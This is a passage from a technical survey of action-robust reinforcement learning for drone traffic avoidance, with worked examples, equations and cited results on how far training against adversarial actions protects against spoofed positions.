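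For example, suppose a drone can pass close to another at a cost of 1 or take a wider path at a cost of 1.5. The close pass is safe if the drone keeps control, but an adversary that takes over at the next step can turn it into a near mid-air collision costing 10. On the wider path, the adversary can't reach the other drone. Without discounting, the close pass has an expected cost of $1+10\alpha$, which is 3 when $\alpha=0.2$, so the agent should take the wider path. The close pass is better only when $\alpha$ is below 0.05.

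The agent thus learns to keep a margin wherever one wrong action could cause serious harm, which may also help when positions are false.

### Policy iteration and its guarantees

When the states are few enough to list in a table, Tessler and colleagues solve the PR-MDP by policy iteration, which starts from any adversary policy and repeats three steps.

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best reply. With a fixed adversary, this is an ordinary MDP that any standard method can solve.
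2. Calculate the value of every state when these two policies share control.
3. In each state, change the adversary's action to the one that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The third step is easy because the equation for $v(s)$ adds the agent's and adversary's terms separately. The adversary can therefore choose the most harmful action without considering what the agent would do at the same step. In most two-player games, the algorithm would have to solve a small game in every state.

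Tessler and colleagues prove that the values converge to the game's unique equilibrium value. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$, 69 rounds are enough to halve it.

They also propose a softer version, which moves the adversary only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new policy in each round. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this is 0.999, so halving the error may take up to 693 rounds. They expect slower changes to make the method less sensitive to errors in the calculated values, but have not proved it.

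The PR-MDP also has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action in the same state, and its equilibrium value is the same whichever side commits first. It is a special case of planning for uncertain dynamics, an older problem. The optimal agent does as well as possible against the worst dynamics that mix a share $1-\alpha$ of the true dynamics with a share $\alpha$ of the dynamics some other policy would produce. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates this to models that limit the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. A takeover with probability $\alpha$ can move at most $\alpha$ of the probability.

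The NR-MDP lacks both properties. Tessler and colleagues show this with the reward $u^2$, which is highest when the executed action is as far as possible from zero in either direction. With $\alpha=0.2$, if the agent always chooses 1, the adversary always chooses −1, so the executed action is 0.6 and the reward is 0.36. If the agent instead chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the adversary cannot predict the sign of the agent's action. Its best choice is then 0, and the agent receives 0.64.

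Randomness helps here because there are two good actions far apart, but it would not help in the earlier example, where the reward has a single peak. Avoiding traffic can resemble either case, since a drone may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Policy iteration can still solve a tabular NR-MDP, but its third step becomes a small game over random policies in every state.

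### With neural networks

An aircraft's position and speed can take far too many values for a table. Tessler and colleagues therefore adapted DDPG, using one network for the agent, another for the adversary and a shared critic $Q$. The critic estimates the return when both have a share of control, so its training targets differ from those of ordinary DDPG:

$$\text{PR-MDP:}\quad r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s',\pi'(s'))+\alpha\, Q'(s',\bar\pi'(s'))\big]$$

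$$\text{NR-MDP:}\quad r+\gamma\, Q'\big(s',\,(1-\alpha)\pi'(s')+\alpha\bar\pi'(s')\big)$$

A prime again marks a network's slowly updated copy. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's weights to lower it.

The convergence proof does not apply to the neural-network version of the algorithm. The proof assumes exact values and a full best reply from the agent in every round, but this version uses an approximate critic and gives the agent only a few gradient steps for each step by the adversary. Both policy networks are also deterministic, so in the NR-MDP the agent cannot randomize its actions even where that would help. Tessler and colleagues therefore describe this version as a heuristic.

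### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on the MuJoCo hopper. They tried five values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.2, various ratios of agent to adversary updates and three exploration schemes. They trained each combination from five random seeds and tested it over 100 episodes without an adversary, using robot masses not used in training.

The PR-MDP worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP was often competitive but erratic, since small changes in the settings could change its performance drastically. The chosen setting was $\alpha=0.1$ for both, with ten agent updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP.

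Tessler and colleagues then used these settings on other simulated robots, sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one or changing the robot's mass. In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances. They suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, discouraging the policy from depending on the exact details of its training. The PR-MDP version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole, possibly because an adversary with a 10% share of control could prevent the agent from succeeding at all.

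Two further experiments examined where the gains came from. In one, the agent acted alone while collecting data, and the adversary affected only the updates. The NR-MDP version kept most of its advantage, but the PR-MDP version needed the adversary to actually take control during training. In the other, the adversary received more updates than the agent. In theory this should make no difference to the PR-MDP, but performance fell. The agent also received fewer updates than usual, which may explain the drop.

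The main tests used random actions and altered masses, which are much milder than an adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. These tests are good evidence that the method handles ordinary disturbances, but they do not measure the worst-case performance it is meant to improve.

### Later tests under stronger attacks

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies against adversaries that search for the most harmful action. In the paper's model, the adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the command, and no component of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$. Unlike in the NR-MDP, this limit is the same for every command.

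Nie and colleagues also don't use an adversary network. Their training target, $r+\gamma\min_{\delta}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)$, assumes the worst disturbance at the next step, which they find by projected gradient descent on the critic. They also train an ordinary critic to estimate performance without interference, and the policy learns from a weighted mix of the two critics. They prove that the exact version converges to the optimal policy, but the neural-network version again only approximates it.

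They compared their method with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics, and with the two action-robust models, the PR-MDP and NR-MDP. Of those two models, they report only the one that scored higher in each test. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under their strongest attack.

| Robot | TD3 | PR-MDP or NR-MDP | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
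| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

For Ant and HalfCheetah, action-robust training reduced the return by more than 80% when there was no attack, and it also did worse than TD3 under attack. For the other two robots, it scored higher than TD3 under the strongest attack, but the margins of error overlap. The clearest benefit was for the hopper under a somewhat weaker attack, where it scored 2,381, compared with 1,110 for TD3.

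These results conflict with the 2019 finding that the adversary improves performance even without disturbances. The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference, since Tessler and colleagues measured their gains against DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3. Nie and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome because they were testing a rival to their own method. Even so, the losses are large enough that it is unsafe to assume action-robust training does not reduce performance in normal operation.

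*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such losses. It argues that a strong adversary keeps pushing the agent into states from which it cannot recover, where it learns little. In air traffic, an adversary that made every collision unavoidable would prevent the controller from learning to avoid one. On a simulated walking task with five random seeds, the paper compared adversaries whose attacks became weaker, became stronger or stayed the same when the walker was close to falling. Weakening the attacks gave the highest returns, and strengthening them made training unstable.

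They also identify a problem in newer algorithms that train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns. An adversary widens the gap between the critics' estimates. If one estimates a return of 10 and the other 6, training uses 6, and frequent large gaps make the agent systematically underestimate returns. Their method adds a penalty for large gaps. The original action-robust DDPG has a single critic, so it avoids this problem but lacks the protection against overestimation.

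### Choosing the adversary's share

Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that a designer only has to set $\alpha$, not list the possible disturbances. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) objects that this method and similar ones still assume a well-tuned set of disturbances. If the set includes unrealistically hard cases, the agent prepares for those and handles likely ones less well.

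The value of $\alpha$ is hard to derive from a real threat. With a decision every three seconds, $\alpha=0.1$ in the PR-MDP means the adversary takes over every 30 seconds on average, which is not a realistic estimate of how often attacks occur. It makes more sense to treat $\alpha$ as a setting for how cautious the controller should be.

Neither the PR-MDP nor the NR-MDP prepares an agent for an attacker who removes actions, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because both always let the agent propose any action. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared replacing actions with removing them in Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards. An adversary that replaced the player's actions lowered the average result from −0.02 to −0.24, while one that made actions unavailable lowered it to −1.01 with the same amount of training. The equivalent for a drone would be losing the ability to slow down.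 The experiment did not include players trained by action-robust methods.

Panda and Guo use the NR-MDP's weighted mix for their drone. Because a deterministic solution may not exist, they optimise over probability distributions of policies.

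## How the action-robust aircraft controller is trained

Panda and Guo applied action-robust training to air mobility in a 2024 article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. The description below comes from two later papers, Panda and Guo's study of policy switching and Panda and colleagues' study of curriculum adaptation. Both use DDPG with the NR-MDP's mix of actions, but unlike Tessler and colleagues, they add random noise to every update of the agent's and the adversary's networks.

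### The flow that moves the drone

Without obstacles, the path planner moves the drone straight towards its goal $P_g$ at a constant speed $C$:

$$v(P) = -C\,\frac{P-P_g}{\lVert P-P_g\rVert}.$$

An obstacle bends this flow. The planner subtracts the obstacle's velocity so that it can treat the obstacle as stationary, multiplies the result by a matrix $M$ that does the bending, and adds the velocity back:

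$$\bar v = M\,(v - v_{\text{obs}}) + v_{\text{obs}}, \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t + \bar v\,\Delta T.$$

How much the flow bends depends on a number $\Gamma$, which grows as the drone gets farther from the obstacle. For a sphere of radius $R$ it is $(d/R)^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre, so $\Gamma$ is 1 at the surface and 4 at two radii. If $n$ is the unit vector pointing outwards from the obstacle and $s$ is a unit vector at right angles to it, the matrix is

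$$M = I - \Gamma^{-1/\rho}\, n n^{\top} + \Gamma^{-1/\varsigma}\, s n^{\top}.$$

In both papers, the last term has a denominator that equals zero when the two vectors are perpendicular. The form above divides by the vectors' lengths instead.

The policy's action is the triple $(\rho, \varsigma, \vartheta)$. The $\rho$ term removes part of the drone's speed towards the obstacle. At a distance of two radii, it removes 25% if $\rho=1$ and 50% if $\rho=2$, so a larger $\rho$ makes the drone start avoiding the obstacle farther out. The $\varsigma$ term adds sideways motion in proportion to the speed of approach, and the angle $\vartheta$ sets the direction of that motion, such as to the left or over the top.

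Panda and colleagues say that $\rho$ and $\varsigma$ control attraction to the goal and repulsion from obstacles, but are inconsistent about which parameter controls which. In the equations, both affect only the bending around obstacles, while the pull towards the goal always has strength $C$.

With several obstacles, the planner takes a weighted average of their matrices, with the most weight on the nearest obstacle. For example, two obstacles with $\Gamma=2$ and $\Gamma=5$ get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively.

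The policy has to learn to keep the drone out of obstacles because the planner does not guarantee this. With a fixed $\rho$, the drone would lose all its speed towards a stationary obstacle at the surface and could not enter it, but the planner shrinks $\rho$ and $\varsigma$ when the drone is very close to the obstacle or the goal. The planner also subtracts only part of a moving obstacle's velocity and moves the drone in discrete steps.

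The adversary proposes values for the same three parameters. Suppose the agent chooses $\rho=2$ and the adversary chooses 0.5. With $\alpha=0.2$, the planner uses 1.7, and at two radii it removes 44% of the approach speed instead of 50%. With $\alpha=0.4$, it removes 37%. The adversary can make the drone avoid traffic badly, but it has almost no influence on the drone's path far from any obstacle, where $\Gamma$ is large and the parameters hardly matter.

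### Observation and reward

The policy receives only the current values of the nine numbers described earlier, which locate the goal and the nearest obstacle. It has no record of earlier observations, so it cannot detect that a reported position has jumped or drifted.

The reward has three parts, which Panda and colleagues weight equally. The first applies when the drone's next position is inside the obstacle's radius $R_{\text{obs}}$:

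$$R_{\text{col}} = -\frac{\lVert P_{t+1}-P_{\text{obs}}\rVert}{R_{\text{obs}}}.$$

As printed, this penalty falls from 1 at the obstacle's edge to 0 at its centre, so grazing an obstacle incurs a larger penalty than flying through the middle. Panda and Guo print the term without the minus sign, which would reward the drone for being inside. Since they call it a penalty, the omission is probably a misprint.

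The second part encourages short routes:

$$R_{\text{path}} = -\frac{\lVert P_{t+1}-P_g\rVert}{\lVert P_{\text{obs}}-P_g\rVert},$$

with a bonus of 3 when the drone is within 0.5 units of the goal. The denominator is the obstacle's distance from the goal, so the penalty changes when the obstacle moves, even if the drone stays where it is. A drone 6 units from the goal loses 0.5 per step if the obstacle is 12 units from the goal, and 2 per step if it is 3 units away.

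The third part penalises flying through a threat zone that extends 0.4 units beyond the obstacle's radius. Its formula subtracts a distance from a vector, which is undefined, so it is unclear what the code computes. If $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the simulation's protective radius of 1.5 units, the most natural reading gives a penalty that rises from 0.3 at the zone's outer edge to about 0.57 at the obstacle. Another reading makes the penalty fall from 0.3 to about 0.03.

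If the code follows the printed formulas, the reward could penalize a long detour more than a brief conflict. Training flights start about 12.8 units from the goal. With an obstacle halfway along the route, the distance penalty is about 2 for each early step, while a step inside the obstacle adds a penalty of at most 1. A high reward in these studies is therefore mainly evidence of an efficient route, and conflicts need to be counted separately.

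### Why gradient training can get stuck

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the agent's network, $\omega$ those of the adversary's, and $J(\theta,\omega)$ the expected return when the two share control. A pure Nash equilibrium is a single pair $(\theta^*,\omega^*)$ that neither side can improve on alone:

$$J(\theta,\omega^*) \le J(\theta^*,\omega^*) \le J(\theta^*,\omega) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \omega.$$

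Such a pair may not exist, as in the earlier example with the reward $u^2$.

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, training may not reach it, as Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show with a game in which each side has only one weight:

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega.$$

The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, where the return is 0, but both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$, where the return is −0.25. If training starts at $\theta=\omega=1$ and takes very small steps, the agent follows its gradient up and the adversary follows its gradient down until they stop at about $\theta=1.37$ and $\omega=0.37$. This value of $\theta$ gives the agent its lowest possible return against this adversary. The agent could get 0 by switching to $\theta=0$, but it stays where it is because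 its gradient is zero.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this happens from every starting point with $\theta\omega>0.5$. Using the curvature as well as the slope does not help, because Newton's method keeps $\theta\omega$ at its starting value.

They argue that large networks make the problem worse, because training must start close enough to the equilibrium in every direction that has such traps. If the chance of starting close enough were one half in each of 20 independent directions, about one run in a million would succeed. Real networks may not behave like this two-weight game, but the example shows that training can settle without finding a good policy.

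### Replacing single networks with distributions

A mixed Nash equilibrium lets each side choose a probability distribution over networks, $p$ for the agent and $q$ for the adversary:

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\omega)\big].$$

This problem is much easier to work with because the average return is linear in each distribution, even though $J$ can be an irregular function of the weights. If the agent uses one distribution 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its average return is 30% of the first distribution's return plus 70% of the second's. The problem therefore has the same structure as a simple game in which each player chooses from a short list of moves.

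*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) developed the approach for image generation, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In the paper's idealised algorithm, each side starts with a probability distribution over possible networks. Every round, the algorithm multiplies each network's probability by $e^{\eta \times \text{payoff}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the payoff is against the opponent's current distribution, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\eta=0.1$, if one network's payoff is always 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148 over 50 rounds.

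Hsieh and colleagues prove that the average of the distributions over $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A more elaborate version has an error proportional to $1/T$, but only if the gradients are exact. Reinforcement learning estimates them from samples, which brings the rate back to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

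No computer can store a probability for every possible setting of thousands of weights. Hsieh and colleagues therefore draw samples from the distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. For the agent, a step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a normal distribution and $\epsilon$ controls the amount of noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards high returns and the noise keeps them moving, so over time they visit good regions more often than bad ones.

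The noise also helps training leave points where plain gradient steps would make no progress. In the two-weight game, suppose the weights have stopped at $\theta=1.37$ and $\omega=0.37$, where their product is 0.5. According to a formula that Kamalaruban and colleagues derive, two noisy updates with a step size of 0.1 reduce the product only to 0.486 on average.

### Evidence for the noise

Kamalaruban and colleagues applied this method to robust reinforcement learning. They tested it on simulated MuJoCo robots in the NR-MDP, with an adversary share of 0.1. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods when test conditions differed from those in training. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where earlier methods had failed.

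In another experiment, they trained an agent with Langevin noise but no adversary. It did as well as or better than agents trained against an adversary by ordinary gradient methods. Some of the robustness of a controller trained with both noise and an adversary may therefore come from the noise. Only a test that removes one at a time can separate their effects.

Panda and Guo compare their action-robust controllers with an NR-MDP controller that differs mainly in being trained without noise, so they can test the effect of the noise. Testing the adversary's effect in the same way would require a controller trained with noise but no adversary, which they did not include.

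Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that sampling makes training more stable. They leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one. They also expect the noise to be slightly harmful in problems without traps.

### The training loop

For the drone, training repeats the following steps.

1. The agent and the adversary observe the same situation, and each proposes values for the three planner parameters. Training adds random exploration noise to both proposals.
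2. The planner uses the weighted mixture of the two proposals and moves the drone.
3. The replay buffer stores the observation, the mixed action, the reward, the next observation and whether the flight has ended.
4. The algorithm draws 128 stored experiences and trains the shared critic towards the NR-MDP target given earlier. If the flight has ended, the target is the reward alone.
5. It updates the agent's and the adversary's weights in opposite directions, adding noise to both. During a short series of such updates, each side trains against a fixed copy of the other.
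6. It averages the weights from the series and uses the result as the starting point for the next one.

The critic receives the mixed action rather than the two separate proposals, so it learns only the value of the combined behaviour. Each side's gradient is multiplied by its share of control, which is 0.9 for the agent and 0.1 for the adversary when $\alpha=0.1$. A weak adversary therefore also learns slowly, unless the optimiser rescales the steps.

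Panda and Guo train the controller for 200 episodes of at most 500 steps each, using the first 30 episodes for exploration. This produces at most 100,000 experiences, and the replay buffer holds a million, so the algorithm never discards any. Late in training, the critic therefore still learns from flights against early, unskilled versions of the adversary.

### How far the algorithm departs from the theory

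The drone papers scale the noise differently from Kamalaruban and colleagues. Their printed update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta J + \psi\,\xi\big),$$

which multiplies the noise by $\eta$ instead of $\sqrt{2\eta}$. Panda and Guo set both the learning rate $\eta$ and, it appears, the noise parameter $\psi$ to 0.1 or less: $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\psi$ is 0.1. The noise in each weight is then about 0.001, compared with 0.014 under the Langevin formula with $\epsilon=0.1$. A further adjustment gives more noise to weights whose gradients vary more, so the true ratio may differ.

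The scaling matters because noise inside the brackets acts like ordinary error in the gradient. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that their negative result also applies to noisy gradients when the steps shrink towards zero. Panda and Guo keep the learning rate fixed, so their noise may still help the networks escape traps, but the sampling theory does not guarantee this.

The averaging also departs from a true mixed equilibrium, in which the drone would pick a network at random from a distribution so that an adversary could not predict its choice. Hsieh and colleagues simplify this by replacing a batch of samples with their mean, and the drone papers also end up with one network that always gives the same action for the same observation. The drone therefore loses the unpredictability that helped the agent in the $u^2$ example.

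Averaging can also be harmful when the sampled networks differ widely. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average might fly straight at it. This is unlikely with Panda and Guo's settings, which give 90% of the weight to the newest network and 9% to the one before. In practice, the controller is close to the latest sample, and the mixed equilibrium is mainly a reason for adding noise during training.

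### What the drone encounters in training

Panda and Guo train the controller on flights that vary little, so the adversary is one of the main sources of unfamiliar situations. The drone always starts near the same point and flies to the same goal, past one obstacle that circles in the horizontal plane. The limits on the drone's movement are loose. The steepest permitted climb is 100 degrees, past vertical, so only the 75-degree limit on descent has any effect.

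Panda and colleagues keep the fixed goal but start each episode with a traffic pattern picked at random from a set of three-dimensional patterns. A policy trained this way is less likely to depend on how one particular obstacle moves. The difference in training traffic, rather than the learning method, may also explain differences between the two studies' results.

### Results for different adversary shares

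Both studies trained a separate controller for each $\alpha$ value of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Panda and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each value. As $\alpha$ rose, the average reward fell and rewards varied more, especially after the exploration phase, and the last 100 episodes showed the same pattern. Panda and Guo also found a wider spread of rewards at higher $\alpha$.

Panda and Guo use this spread to decide when to stop raising $\alpha$. They calculate the entropy of the episode rewards, which measures how unpredictable the rewards are, during and after exploration. A large difference between the two entropies means learning has made the drone's performance more consistent. This difference shrank roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rose. Their algorithm increases $\alpha$ by 0.1 at a time and stops when the difference falls below a threshold.

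The paper attributes the greater randomness to a flatter loss landscape, where many different policies score about equally well. A simpler cause may also contribute. A larger share of each executed action comes from an adversary that is still changing, so the results would vary more even if the agent's policy stayed the same.

The fall in reward does not show how much the controller would lose in normal flight, because the adversary was interfering when Panda and colleagues measured it. Part of the loss is damage that disappears with the adversary, and the rest comes from precautions that the agent keeps taking. The earlier one-step example, in which the agent aims for an action of 0.5, separates the two:

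| Adversary share $\alpha$ | Worst-case loss with the adversary | Loss after removing the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.111 |

In this example, training curves would overstate the loss in normal operation at every value of $\alpha$. But as $\alpha$ increases, the share of the loss that remains without the adversary grows from about 31% to 69%, because the agent overcorrects more and more. The drone's task is far more complicated, so these percentages do not apply to it.

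Panda and Guo do not report a separate test of their controllers without an attack. Panda and colleagues call their controller with $\alpha=0.1$ optimal under normal conditions, but rewards earned while an adversary is interfering cannot show that. The robot experiments described earlier gave conflicting results, so they do not show it either. To find out, an operator would need to test the finished controller with accurate data and no adversary, and measure conflicts and flight times as well as rewards.

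## When protection against altered actions covers false positions

The argument for using action-robust training against spoofing is that a false position makes the policy choose a wrong action, and training has already taught the policy to cope with wrong actions. This argument holds only if the training adversary could have caused those same wrong actions.

### The coverage condition

Let $s$ be the true observation and $\delta$ the error in it. A deterministic policy then outputs $\pi(s+\delta)$ instead of $\pi(s)$. As *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) stresses, the error changes only the policy's input, and the aircraft still moves from its true position.

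In NR-MDP training, the executed action at $s$ is $(1-\alpha)\pi(s)+\alpha b$, where $b$ is the adversary's choice. Training covers the false position if some permitted $b$ gives the same action as $\pi(s+\delta)$. For actions between −1 and 1, this means

$$-\alpha\,\big(1+\pi(s)\big)\;\le\;\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\;\le\;\alpha\,\big(1-\pi(s)\big).$$

If this holds in every state the aircraft reaches, an NR-MDP adversary could have produced the same flight, so spoofing cannot lower the policy's return below its return against the most harmful adversary. Conflicts may still occur at that return, however, and the adversary network used in training may never have learned the most harmful actions.

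The training gives no assurance about a false position that fails the condition, though the resulting action may still be harmless.

### A drone returning to its track

Suppose a drone should follow a straight track running north, and $x$ is its distance east of the track in metres. The policy commands $a=-0.02x$, limited to $[-1,1]$, and a positive command moves the drone east. When the drone is 25 m west of the track ($x=-25$), the policy commands 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, the executed action in training lies between 0.35 and 0.55.

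The policy commands 0.4 if the data place the drone 5 m too far east, and 0.6 if they place it 5 m too far west. Training covers only the first command. Covering both errors would take an $\alpha$ of 0.2.

The same calculation at other distances gives very different results:

| True position $x$ | Command | Executed actions in training | Position errors that training covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 5 m west to 5 m east |
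| −25 m | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 2.5 m west to 7.5 m east |
| −45 m | 0.9 | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.5 m west to 9.5 m east |
| −100 m | 1 | 0.8 to 1 | Any error west, up to 60 m east |

Because the adversary mostly weakens strong commands, training covers the underreaction caused by a hidden conflict better than the overreaction caused by a false alarm. Let 0 now mean holding speed and 1 full braking. Covering a hidden conflict that turns full braking into holding speed requires an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5. Covering a false alarm that turns holding speed into full braking requires an $\alpha$ of 1, which would leave the agent no control. Panda and Guo's largest value was 0.4, which is below both.

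### Steep policies

The slope of the policy determines how much a position error changes the command. In the example, the window of covered errors is 10 m wide wherever the command is below its limit, because the executed actions span 0.2 and the slope is 0.02 per metre. If the policy were ten times as steep, the window would be 1 m wide.

A traffic-avoidance policy's command can change very sharply with position where the policy chooses which side to pass on. Suppose an obstacle is 2 m to the right of a drone's path and the policy commands a hard left turn. A 5 m position error makes the obstacle appear 3 m to the left, so the policy commands a hard right turn, towards the real obstacle. No $\alpha$ below 1 covers this jump from one command limit to the other.

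### Errors that last

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations compound along a trajectory. A lasting error makes coverage difficult because of how far it eventually moves the aircraft. Its duration alone is not a problem, since an NR-MDP adversary can also interfere at every step.

In the track example, if the command sets the drone's sideways speed, a drone whose data place it 5 m too far east will settle 5 m west of the track, where its reported position is on the track and the policy commands 0. If it starts west of the track, training with $\alpha=0.1$ covers the whole flight. But the adversary can hold the drone at most about 5.6 m from the track, where the agent commands 0.11 and that command, weighted by the agent's 90% share of control, exactly offsets the adversary's strongest push. With $\alpha=0.4$, the limit is about 33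 m. Covering the city errors of up to 60 m that Zongo and colleagues simulate would require an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5, at which point the adversary can cancel any command.

The PR-MDP covers a different set of errors. Its adversary may choose any action, so the size of the position error does not matter, but the adversary acts only with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Training therefore covers false observations that occur independently with a probability of at most $\alpha$ per step. It does not cover a steady bias, because the adversary rarely acts for many steps in a row. With $\alpha=0.1$, the chance that it acts at every step in a given run of ten is one in ten billion.

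For policies that output probabilities, the PR-MDP condition is that no action's probability falls by more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value. For example, a policy might slow down with 30% probability, hold speed with 60% and speed up with 10%. With $\alpha=0.1$, a false position must leave these probabilities at at least 27%, 54% and 9%, respectively. A false position that lowers the probability of slowing down to 20% violates the condition, even if holding speed remains the most likely action.

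### When the planner also uses the false position

The coverage condition assumes that the false position affects only the policy. But Panda and Guo's path planner also uses the drone's position, which on a real drone would presumably come from the same receiver.

Suppose the goal is 100 m due north and the drone's reported position is 10 m too far east. The planner then steers about 6 degrees west of the correct course. Far from any obstacle, the policy's three parameters have almost no effect on the path. The training adversary can alter only these parameters, so action-robust training cannot protect against the error at any $\alpha$. This may help explain why Panda and colleagues found that plain DDPG outperformed several robust methods under constant bias.

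### Errors in several aircraft

When only the drone's own position is false, the resulting errors in the directions of the goal and the obstacle may add up or cancel out in the command. Whether training covers the false position therefore depends on how the policy responds to the whole observation.

In shared airspace, the commands of several aircraft can be wrong at once. If false data make two drones on the same route fly 1 m/s too fast for 30 seconds, their separation does not change. If one flies 1 m/s too fast and the other 1 m/s too slow, their separation changes by 60 m. An adversary that alters only one drone's command by 1 m/s can change the separation by only 30 m in the same time.

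Action-robust training covers both errors together only if the adversary controls a share of both drones' commands and can coordinate them. Panda and Guo's single-drone training does not allow this, so it does not prepare the policy for traffic that reacts to false data.

### Attacks on observations alone

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model the spoofing problem directly. Their introductory illustration is a car that drives into a wall because its GPS position is wrong. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, an attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all positions within 5 m. The objective is

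$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r\big(s_t,\pi(\nu(s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad \nu(s)\in B(s).$$

In the NR-MDP, the adversary has the same share of control however the policy responds to position. Here the executed action is $\pi(\nu(s))$, so the attacker's influence depends on the policy. A flat policy, which gives nearly the same command for nearby positions, leaves the attacker little influence. Training on this objective therefore penalizes unnecessary steepness, whereas NR-MDP training does not, because the agent always sees the true state.

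This also makes the problem harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the attacker makes the ordinary optimal policy choose the wrong action in every state and earn a total reward of zero. A policy that acts at random earns more, because false observations do not affect it. They also prove that some problems have no policy that is best in every state, since doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. A PR-MDP always has a policy that is best in every state.

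Finding the strongest attack on a finished policy is easier. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) shows that the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false observations and whose reward is the agent's loss. Such an MDP always has an optimal attack that depends only on the current state. A drifting error is therefore no more harmful than the worst memoryless attack, provided that the error stays within $B(s)$ and the agent's policy has no memory.

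### Penalising steepness

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and a permitted false one. The constant is

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the coefficient in the bound is 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the total variation distance is below about 1%. The bound is a reason to keep the policy from changing much between nearby states, but it is not a useful safety certificate for an aircraft.

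For DDPG, they add a training penalty proportional to

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\rVert.$$

In the track example, with errors of up to 5 m, this is 0.1 wherever the command stays below its limit. Halving the slope would halve the penalty, but the drone would also return to its track half as fast. The slope cannot be zero, because a controller that ignores position cannot avoid traffic.

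They tested the penalty on simulated robots and compared it with a simpler remedy, training DDPG on attacked observations at every step. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks, for the median of 11 trained controllers.

| Robot | DDPG | DDPG trained on attacked observations | DDPG with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 1,082 / −52 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
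| Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 973 / 24 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 462 / 302 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty greatly improved performance under attack and reduced it little or not at all without one, while the simpler remedy was worse than no defence. These results support targeting the policy's response to false observations. Zhang and colleagues did not test action-robust training, so the results do not show that the penalty beats it. They tested small changes to a robot's inputs, which differ from a large, lasting position bias.

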